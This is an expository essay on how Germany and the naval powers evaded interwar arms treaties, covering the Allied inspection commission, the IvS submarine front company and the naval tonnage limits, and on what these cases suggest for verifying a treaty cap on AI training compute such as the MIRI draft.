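# Covert rearmament under the interwar treaties and its lessons for verifying limits on AI

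## What the interwar treaties limited and what a limit on AI would cover

Covert rearmament means building up forbidden military strength while appearing to keep a treaty. Many of the classic cases come from the years between the world wars. The Treaty of Versailles disarmed Germany in 1919, and from 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their warships. Governments evaded both sets of rules by hiding weapons, moving work abroad, trading through front companies (firms that conceal their real owner, business or customer) and declaring false figures. Here, an evasion route is any way of gaining a restricted capability while appearing to keep the limit.

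Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised processors, and some researchers want governments to limit that training by treaty, much as they once limited battleships. Such a treaty would depend on verification, which means using declarations, inspections, measurements and intelligence to check whether a party is keeping the agreement.

### The disarmament of Germany

The main limits are in the Treaty of Versailles, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919). Germany had to cut its army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, by 31 March 1920, and could use it only to keep order at home and control the frontiers. The treaty abolished conscription and required volunteers to enlist for twelve years and new officers to serve for twenty-five.

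The twelve-year term of service mattered because it limited how many trained men Germany could call on to expand its army. An army of 100,000 conscripts serving two years each would return about 50,000 trained men to civilian life each year. With twelve-year terms, the number would be roughly 8,000, plus early discharges, which the treaty capped at 5,000 a year.

Germany had to dissolve the General Staff, which had planned its wars, and could not bring it back "in any form". It could not make or import tanks, armoured cars or poison gas. Article 198, in extracts that the French Senate publishes, barred it from having military or naval air forces. Germany could make arms only in factories whose location the Allied governments had approved, and within three months it had to close every other establishment that made, stored or designed war material. It could not import or export arms.

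Several clauses restricted the spread of military knowledge. Universities, veterans' societies and shooting clubs could not involve themselves in military matters. Germany could not send military missions abroad and had to take steps to stop its nationals from joining foreign forces as instructors.

The German navy could keep in commission six older battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, with 15,000 men and no submarines. New ships could only replace old ones, and a new armoured ship could not exceed 10,000 tons. These figures come from the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, part of an annotated edition of the treaty. According to its notes, Britain stopped holding Germany to the naval clauses in June 1935, when it agreed to a German fleet of 35 per cent of British tonnage. Three months earlier, Germany had openly brought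 back conscription and begun an air programme.

Three Allied commissions, for land, sea and air, supervised Germany's disarmament. The articles in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* allowed their members to go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable. The German government had to supply the documents they needed and pay their costs. On paper, few inspectors have had wider powers. But Article 203 gave the commissions control over the clauses that had a deadline, such as those on surrendering guns and breaking up ships. Permanent bans have no deadline, so the mandate covered Germany's initial disarmament better than its later compliance with those bans.

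The air commission ended in March 1922, though a smaller committee carried on until August 1926. The naval commission ended in September 1924. The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission (hereafter the Control Commission), which inspected disarmament on land, left on 31 January 1927. The Reichswehr, the German armed forces from 1919 to 1935, had been hiding weapons from the outset, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* (1919).

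### The naval treaties

The naval powers negotiated their limits. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference of 1921 by offering to give up 846,000 tons of American battleships, finished and unfinished, if Britain and Japan also made large cuts. In the end the United States gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to *Naval Treaties* (2012), by Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk.

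The treaties measured ships by standard displacement, which was a ship's weight with crew, weapons, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The treaty text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives this definition, and both later treaties kept it for surface ships. Other terms changed a good deal between treaties.

| Treaty | Powers under its limits | What the limits counted | In force |
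|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of capital ships (in effect, battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers; size and guns of each ship | 17 August 1923 to 31 December 1936 |
| London, 1930 | United States, British Commonwealth, Japan | Total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, on top of the 1922 limits | 27 October 1930 to 31 December 1936 |
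| London, 1936 | United States, France, most of the British Commonwealth; Italy from December 1938 | Size and guns of each ship, with no totals | From 29 July 1937, with a planned end on 31 December 1942 |

Under the Washington treaty the United States and the British Empire could each hold 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many cruisers or submarines a navy could build. Competition moved legally into heavy cruisers and submarines, as Arms Control Wonk describes.

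The 1930 treaty closed much of that gap for three powers. NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* limits each of them to 52,700 tons of submarines, for example. France and Italy signed the treaty but never accepted these limits, and an escape clause let any of the three powers exceed its limits if shipbuilding by an outside power threatened its security.

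Japan, unhappy with its smaller share, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave both treaties at the end of 1936, as it was entitled to do. The treaty that replaced them had weaker limits on quantity but required more paperwork. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a government had to send the others a ship's particulars at least four months before laying its keel. Japan did not join. By 1938 the American, British and French naval authorities had concluded that Japan was building capital ships above 35,000 tons. Japan declined to give information, and the three governments raised their own limit to 45,000 tons, according to the notes of the U.S. State Department.

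None of these treaties let one navy measure another's ships. Each government reported its own figures, and some navies took advantage of this to understate their ships' weight.

The naval treaties' lack of inspectors was connected to how their limits came about. The naval powers chose their limits, could leave on notice and took each other's declarations largely on trust. The Treaty of Versailles imposed limits on Germany. The U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army* records that in 1919 the German delegation offered to accept the main ideas of the military clauses if Germany could join the League of Nations at once and other states disarmed in the same way within two years. The treaty's preamble to those clauses presented German disarmament as a step towards a general limitation of armaments. Many Germans saw only a one-sided penalty, and officials who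 felt that way had a motive to obstruct the inspectors.

An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to be negotiated, as the naval treaties were, since neither country could dictate terms to the other. It would probably need inspection closer to that under Versailles. No interwar treaty combined negotiated terms with inspection of that kind.

### What a limit on AI could count

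An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts these numbers. Developers train models on AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

A treaty could cap the number of chips. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them as one might count guns. But the same chip can train a new model or run an old one for ordinary customers, so a cap would also restrict harmless work.

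A treaty could instead limit capabilities, such as the ability to design a weapon or automate AI research. Such a limit would be closest to what worries people. The MIRI draft discussed below presents this as the preferable approach, but its commentary concedes that no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Testing the model after training may be too late, because a dangerous model would already exist and someone may have copied it.

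Rules on use restrict what people do with AI models rather than the models themselves. The Treaty of Versailles had a similar rule, which confined the German army to keeping internal order and controlling the frontiers. Outsiders can count soldiers more easily than they can establish what officers intend to do with them, and the intended use of software is similarly hard to establish.

That leaves training compute, which most proposals count. It is fairly easy to define, and a developer can estimate it before a run begins. It also has a physical footprint, because a large run needs thousands of costly chips from a narrow supply chain. In 2025 Nvidia designed the vast majority of these chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them.

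Compute is a proxy for capability, though, as displacement was for fighting power. Welded hulls and other weight savings let German designers fit unusually heavy guns and armour into a nominal 10,000 tons. Similarly, better training methods get more capability from a fixed number of FLOP.

### The MIRI draft in chips and days

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out treaty text, article by article, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The draft is useful even to readers who doubt MIRI's forecast, because it gives numbers where most proposals use general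 descriptions.

It has three compute thresholds, meaning amounts of training compute above which a rule applies:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, new training is illegal.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, further training of an existing model is illegal. This covers models that predate the agreement, many of which already took more than 10^24 FLOP to train.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report a run in advance, hand over its code and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must both approve it.

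Anyone may train a model without permission if the training uses less than 10^22 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the top threshold, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent because its limits also forced the parties to scrap existing ships. They want a safety margin because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous and because training methods keep improving.

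A second rule requires any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility under monitoring. Each government has 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of them, with locations and serial numbers where available, and must update the register at least every 90 days.

The choice of sixteen chips reflects how long they would take to perform a given amount of computation. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision format that the draft assumes. At half that speed, which the draft calls realistic but optimistic, sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The other times below are scaled in proportion from these two, though real clusters would lose some efficiency as they grew.

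| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding the site, in the draft's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |

A hidden site of 1,000 chips, which intelligence services might or might not find, could violate the main prohibition in under two weeks. The largest cluster that an owner may keep unmonitored could push an existing model past the 10^23 limit in about ten weeks. The draft treats large modifications to published models as preventable, which looks optimistic at this cluster size. It does allow for lowering the monitoring threshold to eight chips, and it acknowledges that its numbers are guesses.

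### The position in December 2026

No binding international cap on AI training existed. People had proposed pacing development, banning superintelligence and agreeing on international principles, but Scher and colleagues had written that the political will for their own proposed agreement was missing.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, were at least talking. Earlier in 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule would cover how AI is used, but neither side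 had explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The leaders disagreed on wider rules, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

### Correct and complete declarations

Almost every arms limit starts with a declaration, such as how many ships a party has and what they weigh, or how many factories it has and where they are. Verification then has to establish whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what the party reported is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the party reported everything it had to.

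A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. It is incorrect if a known battleship weighs more than its stated displacement, which a verifier with access to the ship could measure. It is incomplete if it omits rifles hidden behind a false wall. Measurements at the declared depots will not reveal those rifles, so inspectors have to search elsewhere or hear about them from someone who knows. The Versailles commissions had the legal power to investigate both problems anywhere in Germany. Under the naval treaties, a government that doubted another's figures had only its own intelligence and diplomacy.

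The MIRI draft makes the same division. Inspectors at a declared data centre could rerun a sample of the reported computations to check whether the operator had described them correctly. To find undeclared data centres, governments would use intelligence, whistleblowers, records of chip sales and inspections at short notice. Finding undeclared data centres is harder than checking declared ones, and it gets harder as the forbidden quantity shrinks.

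A party can also pass both tests and still gain what the limit was meant to deny it. The navies that built heavy cruisers in the 1920s could report every one accurately, because the Washington treaty did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have.

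## Allied weapons inspectors in Germany, 1920 to 1927

The Control Commission spent seven years checking Germany's declarations and supervised the destruction of millions of weapons. But it never got a reliable figure for how many Germany had to begin with, and it left while Germany was still breaching several clauses of the treaty.

### Powers and staff

The treaty required Germany to disarm under the Commission's supervision. Under Article 208, Germany had to report the location of its munitions depots, the guns in its remaining fortresses, and the location and operations of its arms factories. The Commission took delivery of surplus weapons at places it chose and supervised their destruction. The Commission's upkeep cost Germany about 21.8 million gold marks, according to U.S. State Department notes.

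The Commission controlled very little, despite its name. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, compares its role to the French *contrôle*, which means checking or auditing. If a German officer blocked an inspection, the Commission could not punish him. It had to complain to the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of Allied ambassadors in Paris, and hope for diplomatic pressure or sanctions. Its mandate covered only clauses with a deadline, and the treaty's twenty-three military deadlines applied to only about half of the conditions Germany had to meet.

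General Charles Nollet of France, the Commission's first president, put its staff at 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. *German Disarmament after World War I* (Shuster 2006) gives a peak of more than 1,200. Three branches based in Berlin dealt with manpower, armaments and fortifications. The armaments branch also opened offices in Düsseldorf and Stuttgart, according to an exhibit by the Military Postal History Society. It kept eight officers permanently in Essen, where the arms maker Krupp had its main works. The German government objected that a right to visit factories did not include a right to stay in them, but the Allies overruled the objection.

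Tanner (1992), who studied the inspections for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, counted 33,381 of them in the Commission's 39 and a half months of activity, or about 28 a day. General John Morgan, a British officer in the manpower branch, still thought the staff far too small for its task, and Burns and Urquidi agree.

France dominated the Commission. It held four of the nine votes, partly because French officers took the places meant for Americans after the US Senate rejected the treaty. In 1923 the Conference of Ambassadors required unanimous decisions, which gave the British a veto.

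### How a visit worked

The inspectors had the right to go anywhere, but they travelled with a German liaison officer. The treaty required Germany to attach a representative to each Allied commission, and the German military set up offices, called Peace Commissions, to stand between the inspectors and the sites they wanted to see.

Burns and Urquidi describe how German liaison officers obstructed inspections. Sometimes the liaison officer did not turn up, or disappeared partway through a visit, which gave the officer in charge of the barracks or factory an excuse to refuse entry. Liaison officers avoided questions by saying they needed higher authority to answer. They also delayed visits by saying a crowd might attack the inspectors. Each delay gave people at the site time to prepare.

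The separate naval commission had the same trouble. In 1920 it complained that liaison officers "create obstacles and unpleasantness at every turn" and were helping to conceal war material. In January 1921 it reported that obstruction had almost stopped the destruction of weapons. Violence was rarer, though crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt in October 1922 and at Passau a month later. General Francis Bingham, the British head of the armaments branch, described these as exceptions and gave the Germans some credit for how smoothly the work had gone overall.

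The inspectors also depended on German documents, and their late start caused lasting problems. The treaty came into force in January 1920, nearly seven months after Germany signed it, and in the meantime the German army demobilised without Allied supervision. Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians, and Germany said it had already destroyed others. The Commission asked for lists of the war material Germany had held at the armistice in November 1918, but the Allies were still demanding them in September 1922. Without these lists, the inspectors had no starting total from which to subtract what they destroyed, so they could not work out how much remained.

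The treaty did not define "war material". Morgan asked whether the term covered a field kitchen, an ambulance or a lorry. Bingham's branch had to decide what distinguished a sporting rifle from a military one, although he admitted that practically the same machinery made both. Nitrogen compounds could be used to make either fertiliser or gunpowder.

The Commission paid informers to make up for poor German cooperation. Tanner quotes a secret instruction that allowed a reward of up to 2.5 per cent of the value of the material, capped at 10,000 marks and payable only once inspectors had found it. The money came from funds that Germany had advanced for the Commission's allowances. Tanner also repeats a claim that the Commission received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe for a country of about 60 million people. Still, informers could reveal material hidden outside the declared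 depots.

### What the inspectors destroyed

The British government published running totals of the weapons that Germany gave up. The figures for May 1920 and for 1922 come from Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament (Hansard 1920; Hansard 1922).

| Weapons | Surrendered by 27 May 1920 | Destroyed by 27 May 1920 | Surrendered by July 1922 | Destroyed by July 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
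| Guns and barrels | 23,877 | 9,102 | 33,484 | 33,410 |
| Machine guns | 37,262 | 4,002 | 87,377 | 87,351 |
| Rifles and carbines | 1,485,489 | 599,980 | 4,382,839 | 4,369,330 |
| Aircraft | Not given | Not given | 14,731 (by 5 February) | 14,260 (by 5 February) |

A separate air commission handled the aircraft. Germany had also destroyed 6,051 unfinished guns before the inspectors arrived, and the Control Commission checked the records for these.

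Other totals differ. Tanner cites a May 1922 newspaper report that 5,855,000 rifles and carbines and 104,000 machine guns had been destroyed, well above the British figures for two months later. Despite these differences, the destruction was clearly extensive. Nollet said that by 1923 the Allies had destroyed more material than Germany had owned when the war began.

Allied threats did much to speed up disarmament. In May 1921 the Allies warned Germany that they would occupy the Ruhr, its main industrial region, unless it met their demands on disarmament and reparations. By the autumn Germany had carried out most of the military terms.

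The inspectors did well with factories, which are hard to hide. According to Burns and Urquidi, they found about twice as many arms facilities as Germany had reported, which is the best evidence that the Commission could detect an incomplete declaration. The Commission's engineers destroyed shell presses, gun lathes and powder plants, and let other works convert to civilian production. In 1924 Bingham reported that the Commission had inspected nearly 7,000 factories and that 6,920 had made the required changes. But he would not promise that the owners would be unable to return them to arms production in a war. To rule that out, the Allies would have had to demolish much of German industry.

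### The weapons that stayed hidden

By July 1922 the Commission believed it had nearly finished. A War Office minister told the British Parliament that all important surplus stocks had been handed over, and that extremist parties might still be hiding "a negligible number" of guns, machine guns and rifles.

On 26 February 1927, less than a month after the inspectors left, General Wilhelm Heye, the German army's commander, gave the cabinet the army's own count of its illegal stocks. Burns and Urquidi give his figures as roughly 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns, 400 trench mortars, 600 light guns and 75 heavy guns. That was more than three rifles for every soldier the treaty allowed. The stocks equalled about 8 per cent of the rifles and 14 per cent of the machine guns surrendered by July 1922, but only 2 per cent of the artillery, which was harder to hide.

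Heye's figures show that the hidden stock was substantial by the time inspection ended. They do not separate wartime weapons from any that Germany had made or imported since, so the Commission had not necessarily overlooked 350,000 rifles in 1922. The stock was also less useful than its size suggests. Heye said the ammunition would last for a single day of battle, and he complained that the army had no heavy artillery, tanks, pilots or gas weapons.

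### Two years with almost no inspections

In September 1922 the Allies offered to replace the Commission with a smaller body once Germany had reorganised its police, finished converting certain factories, surrendered its surplus weapons, handed over the armistice figures, and properly enforced its laws against conscription and the arms trade. Germany replied that any further supervision belonged to the League of Nations.

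Before the two sides could settle this, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations, not hidden weapons. The occupation still stopped the inspections. Germany answered with passive resistance and refused to receive any inspection team that included French or Belgian officers, and the British would not continue without them. Inspectors made only three visits in 1923.

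Allied inspectors made two visits in January 1924, amid some violence. Germany then insisted that these had been the last, but the Allies disagreed. Germany did not accept a general inspection of the whole country until 30 June, after an Allied ultimatum and a change of government in France.

Burns and Urquidi date Germany's systematic effort to evade the treaty from the Ruhr occupation, which convinced many German officers that they needed forces beyond the legal limit. The occupation, a sanction over reparations, thus strengthened the motive for secret rearmament and also removed the inspectors for most of two years. If the Allies had kept the disputes over reparations and disarmament separate, the inspectors could at least have kept working.

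### The general inspection and General Walch's report

The general inspection ran from 8 September 1924 to 25 January 1925. The Commission made almost 800 visits in the first six weeks and, by Tanner's count, more than 2,000 in all. Its president, General Camille Walch of France, had taken over on 1 July 1924, according to *Military Inter-Allied Commission of Control*, an entry in Dodis, a Swiss database of diplomatic documents.

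Walch and other Allied generals signed a report on the results on 15 February 1925. They concluded that Germany's military situation had changed only slightly since 1922, and much of their evidence concerned how officials had stopped them from looking.

Papers Past's *Automatic Explosion Threat*, a newspaper account of the report, describes two experiments with document requests. The German authorities had complained that inspectors asked for too many files and should name each document they wanted, so that German staff could check whether it existed. In the first experiment, the inspectors offered to name one document and asked only to watch German staff check that it existed. The Germans refused. In the second, the inspectors identified a document by number and date and received it, but had barely started reading when the Germans asked for it back.

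Inspectors also had trouble getting into buildings. At Potsdam in December 1924, they waited eight hours outside a building near a cavalry barracks. The Germans said that it belonged to a private tenant whom nobody could find, although the inspectors could see war material from outside. Someone hinted that breaking down the door would set off an explosive device. Elsewhere, according to Papers Past's *Germany's Rifle Stores*, inspectors heard that powerful mines protected the depots they wanted to open.

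The biggest find was at a factory in Wittenau, Berlin, which held 113,000 rough castings for rifle barrels, 17,000 for machine-gun barrels, 10,000 finished pistol barrels and about a hundred cases of weapon-making tools. When the inspectors sealed the doors of suspect buildings there, people removed material through the windows. Tanner records that inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns at a factory in Saxony. Barrels are sensible to hide because they are among the harder parts of a gun to make and take up little room.

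Walch's team also reported that the army was again using about thirty military establishments that it should have closed, that Krupp had done nothing to remove forbidden machinery from its old heavy-gun workshop, and that young volunteers were training with the army for about two months at a time. The detailed evidence went into annexes, which the Allies reportedly kept secret to protect German informers. Informers were at risk because German courts were trying people for high treason on suspicion of revealing secret depots.

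Tanner summarises the same inspection more favourably, saying that Germany complied in 95 per cent of cases. Both descriptions could be fair, because such a percentage gives a missing regulation the same weight as a hidden arms depot or a secret training programme.

### Why the Commission left

The Allies could have used the inspectors' findings to prolong inspection for years, but at first they used them to justify staying in the Rhineland. Their troops were due to leave the zone around Cologne in January 1925, but the Allies refused to withdraw them until Germany corrected its treaty violations. In June they sent Berlin a list of thirteen violations, with several dozen specific charges.

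The politics changed in 1925, when Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno agreements. Britain and France wanted the improvement in relations to last. Krupp began to demolish its great gunmaking plant in October. By November the Allied military advisers considered three main issues unresolved: the general staff, which the army had rebuilt under another name, the strength of the police, and secret military associations. The Allies left the Cologne zone by the end of January 1926 without resolving them.

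New problems turned up during 1926, including work to modernise fortresses on the eastern border. In July, Walch sent Berlin further demands. A diplomatic correspondent in Papers Past's *General Walsch's Note* expected Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister, to ignore them in public until Germany joined the League, when the Commission would disappear. That was close to what happened, as Germany joined in September and the Allies announced on 11 December that the Commission would leave on 31 January 1927. They had accepted German promises on the police, short-term recruits and illegal military groups. A law on arms exports and the dispute over the fortresses still had to be settled.

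In the dispute over fortresses, the Allies had wanted Germany to demolish 88 works and Germany had offered 20. They agreed on 28 as the Commission closed. Germany refused to admit another inspection team but accepted visits by individual Allied experts, who confirmed by the middle of 1927 that the demolition was complete. An agreed list of sites and a few specialists were enough to verify this, but the same approach would not have worked for finding rifles.

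Few people familiar with the matter thought Germany had fully complied. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allies' chief military adviser on German disarmament, announced that it had, but the American magazine Time wrote that this was untrue and that he knew it. The magazine still supported withdrawing the inspectors because it thought Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. Morgan, who wanted the Allies to hold Germany to the letter of the treaty, said they had conceded the withdrawal to secure the Locarno treaties.

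### The League's right to investigate

Supervision now passed to the League under Article 213 of the treaty. Germany had promised "to give every facility for any investigation" that the League's Council considered necessary. The Council had a permanent right to order investigations by majority vote, so no single member could block one. Yet the League never inspected anything in Germany, and no government asked it to.

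The Commission had officers in Germany who could visit a factory as part of their ordinary work. The League had no such staff there. To start an investigation under Article 213, a government would have had to openly accuse Germany, by then a fellow member, and persuade a majority of the Council to agree. France had sought a permanent system of inspection for the Rhineland, but gave up the demand in December 1926 after Germany and Britain opposed it.

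Some military experts stayed in Germany until 1930 but had no right to inspect sites. The Allies otherwise relied on military attachés, spies and published material. Foch's staff read German newspapers and trade catalogues, and in one catalogue they found the aircraft firm Rohrbach advertising military planes from its Copenhagen branch. When Foch protested about such cases to the Conference of Ambassadors, the British representative answered that only the League now had jurisdiction.

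Burns and Urquidi conclude from attachés' reports that ordinary intelligence detected violations about as well as the Commission had. But governments could not easily use evidence from intelligence. In 1933 Britain declined to support a French case against Germany at the League partly because its information came from secret sources. An inspector's signed report would have been easier to publish, although the secret annexes of 1925 show that inspectors' evidence could also be difficult to use.

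### How well inspection worked

Historians who rate the inspections a success point to how weak Germany remained. Shuster argues that the inspectors destroyed the country's ability to threaten European security. Burns and Urquidi note that in the mid-1920s it lacked tanks, military aircraft, heavy artillery, chemical weapons and submarines. Even in 1931 the army had only about ten tanks and seventy aircraft. From 1925 its mobilisation plans called for 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men, but its ordnance office thought this unrealistic because the army did not have enough arms. Hitler ordered the army to raise that force in 1933, but it needed more than eighteen months to do so because its old stocks had been destroyed, and this delay gave the Allies more time.

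Inspection was not the only cause of Germany's military weakness. The historian Berenice Carroll, whose work Burns and Urquidi summarise, found no significant increase in rearmament after the Commission left. Money was short, many Germans supported disarmament, and governments feared the diplomatic consequences of being caught. However, the inspectors had already removed most of the wartime weapons, so later governments started from a much lower base.

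Critics pay more attention to what survived. John Wheeler-Bennett, a British historian of the German army, wrote that its commander, Hans von Seeckt, had evaded the disarmament clauses with "staggering success". Tanner doubts that the small professional army mattered as much as some historians claim, and thinks that continued weapons research and testing did more harm. Foreign officers in uniform, free to enter any building, also humiliated many Germans, and Tanner thinks the resentment eventually outweighed any gain in security. That is harder to establish than a count of rifles, because reparations, the Ruhr occupation and the economic crisis also caused resentment, and the inspectors' share is hard to separate.

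Burns and Urquidi overstate the Commission's success when they write that no significant evasion escaped it. They list German military work in the Soviet Union as something the Commission did not uncover, and the public learned of that work from the press in 1926. They also admit that captured archives may make the inspections look more effective than they were, since perhaps "those who violate treaties do not write documents for historians to find".

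The Commission did best with artillery and factories. It found the revived general staff in 1923 and 1924, and the illegal training of recruits soon afterwards, but it could not destroy an officer's knowledge or stop a planning office from reappearing under another name. It also had no right of access outside Germany, so a German firm could design a forbidden weapon in a neighbouring country without being subject to inspection.

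## The Dutch submarine design company and the German navy's secret funds

German shipbuilders evaded the Versailles ban on submarines, which covered even commercial ones, by working through the Netherlands. Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS, Dutch for "engineering office for shipbuilding"), a front company in The Hague, designed submarines for foreign navies. It was nominally Dutch, but German shipyards owned it, German engineers ran it and the German navy subsidised it.

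### A German design team with a Dutch address

Three German shipbuilders founded IvS on 21 July 1922: Krupp's Germaniawerft in Kiel, AG Weser in Bremen and AG Vulcan, which had yards in Hamburg and Stettin. When American prosecutors opened their case against Krupp's directors at Nuremberg, they quoted a Krupp memorandum that gave the company's purpose as "the preservation and further implementation of German U-boat experiences" (Harvard Law School Library, *Transcript for NMT 10*, 1947). Admiral Paul Behncke, who commanded the navy, approved the plan. The navy wanted to keep a submarine design office together and in practice through work for foreign customers.

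The technical director was Hans Techel, formerly head of submarine design at Germaniawerft. For almost three years he and his staff worked from Kiel while IvS settled legal formalities with the Dutch government. In 1925 a team of eleven moved to The Hague.

The navy's subsidies came from secret funds under Captain Walter Lohmann. IvS kept in touch with naval headquarters through a second front company, Mentor Bilanz, according to *The Lohmann Affair*, an article from the CIA's in-house journal.

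### Why foreign orders mattered

Submarine designers need to see their boats built to find out whether their ideas work. A foreign order let the German team test a real submarine, and the customer paid for most of it.

Krupp had tried this before IvS existed. In 1920 Germaniawerft sold submarine blueprints to Japan with the German navy's approval. Techel supervised construction at the Kawasaki yard, and a German officer with long submarine experience joined the trials and reported to Berlin.

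The first IvS boats went to Turkey. The Fijenoord yard in Rotterdam built two of them to an updated version of a German First World War design. Dutch newspapers wrote about them in June 1927, so they were hardly a secret. Finnish yards then built the three Vetehinen-class boats, of about 500 tons each, and the 100-ton Saukko to IvS designs for the Finnish navy. IvS wrote its contracts so that its employees, many of them former German naval men, could help select and train crews and take part in sea trials.

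But foreign navies ordered submarines to meet their own needs, which were not necessarily Germany's. The German navy therefore also financed two prototypes built to its own requirements, one in Spain and one in Finland.

### From Vesikko to the Type II

The Finnish prototype led directly to Germany's first new submarines. Karl Bartenbach, a retired German commander, worked in Finland as naval expert to the country's defence forces while secretly serving as the German navy's liaison officer. Berlin wanted him to develop a submarine of 200 to 250 tons that could fight as well as the much larger Vetehinen class.

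- **1930:** After several meetings with the Finnish government, IvS ordered the boat from the Crichton-Vulcan yard in Turku on 9 October. The agreement did not mention Germany. It gave Finland the first option to buy and otherwise allowed a sale only to a member of the League of Nations that had the right to own submarines.
- **1931 to 1933:** The yard began construction on 7 March 1931 and launched the boat on 10 May 1933 under its yard number, CV 707. It displaced 254 tons on the surface and had three torpedo tubes. Its builders could weld the whole hull instead of riveting it, which made it stronger under pressure and less likely to leak oil. It could dive to 150 metres, more than twice as deep as earlier German submarines.
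- **1933 to 1934:** German crews tested CV 707 among the islands off Turku. Finland took it over in August 1934 and later named it Vesikko.
- **1935:** The Deutsche Werke yard in Kiel built six almost identical boats, U-1 to U-6, which the navy called Type IIA. German yards built another 44 boats of improved Type II versions before and during the Second World War.

Under the sale conditions, Germany could not legally buy CV 707, but it did not need to because it already had the drawings and test results.

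The Spanish boat was larger, at about 750 tons. In 1926 Lohmann and Captain Wilhelm Canaris, later the head of German military intelligence, arranged for a yard in Cádiz to build it to an IvS design. Its torpedo tubes suppressed the air bubble that normally gave away a submarine's position when it fired. Spain lost interest in the finished boat, and Turkey bought it in 1935. Burns and Urquidi identify it as the model for the German U-25 and U-26. Together with the Vetehinen class, it also influenced the Type VII, the most numerous German submarine of the Second World War. The Soviet navy developed its S class from the Spanish boat as well.

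### Twelve submarines by October 1935

On 16 March 1935 Germany openly rejected the treaty's military limits. Its first new submarine entered service fifteen weeks later, on 29 June. This was eleven days after the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which made German submarines legal in Britain's view. Another submarine followed about every eight days. By 1 October the navy had twelve in service with trained crews, and by the time German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936 it had eighteen.

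These figures come from Captain Schuessler's *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (1937), a secret history that the naval high command published and prosecutors at the Krupp trial quoted. It credited the work abroad with making such speed possible. But Schuessler had a reason to exaggerate. According to a German admiral's testimony, which Burns and Urquidi accept, the navy produced the book to answer Nazis who accused the navy of not resisting the treaty hard enough.

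The fifteen weeks also exclude the preparations inside Germany. In 1933 the navy had opened a school for submarine crews in Kiel, calling it a submarine defence school. Workers secretly gathered submarine parts there before the order to build arrived, and at the beginning of 1935 Hitler authorised the assembly of twelve boats. IvS had supplied a tested design, but the breakout also depended on the parts and trained men in Kiel. Inspectors might have found these, but the Allied naval commission had left Germany in 1924.

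### Whether IvS broke the treaty

German officials maintained that private firms working abroad did not break the letter of the treaty. In a Nuremberg transcript published by the history website PHDN, one witness told interrogators that the navy had developed its submarines "not in Germany and not in the Navy, but in Holland".

This defence was partly right. Turkey and Finland could lawfully own submarines, and Dutch and Finnish companies could lawfully design and build them. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the foreign projects certainly violated the spirit of the treaty, but leave open whether the projects violated its wording.

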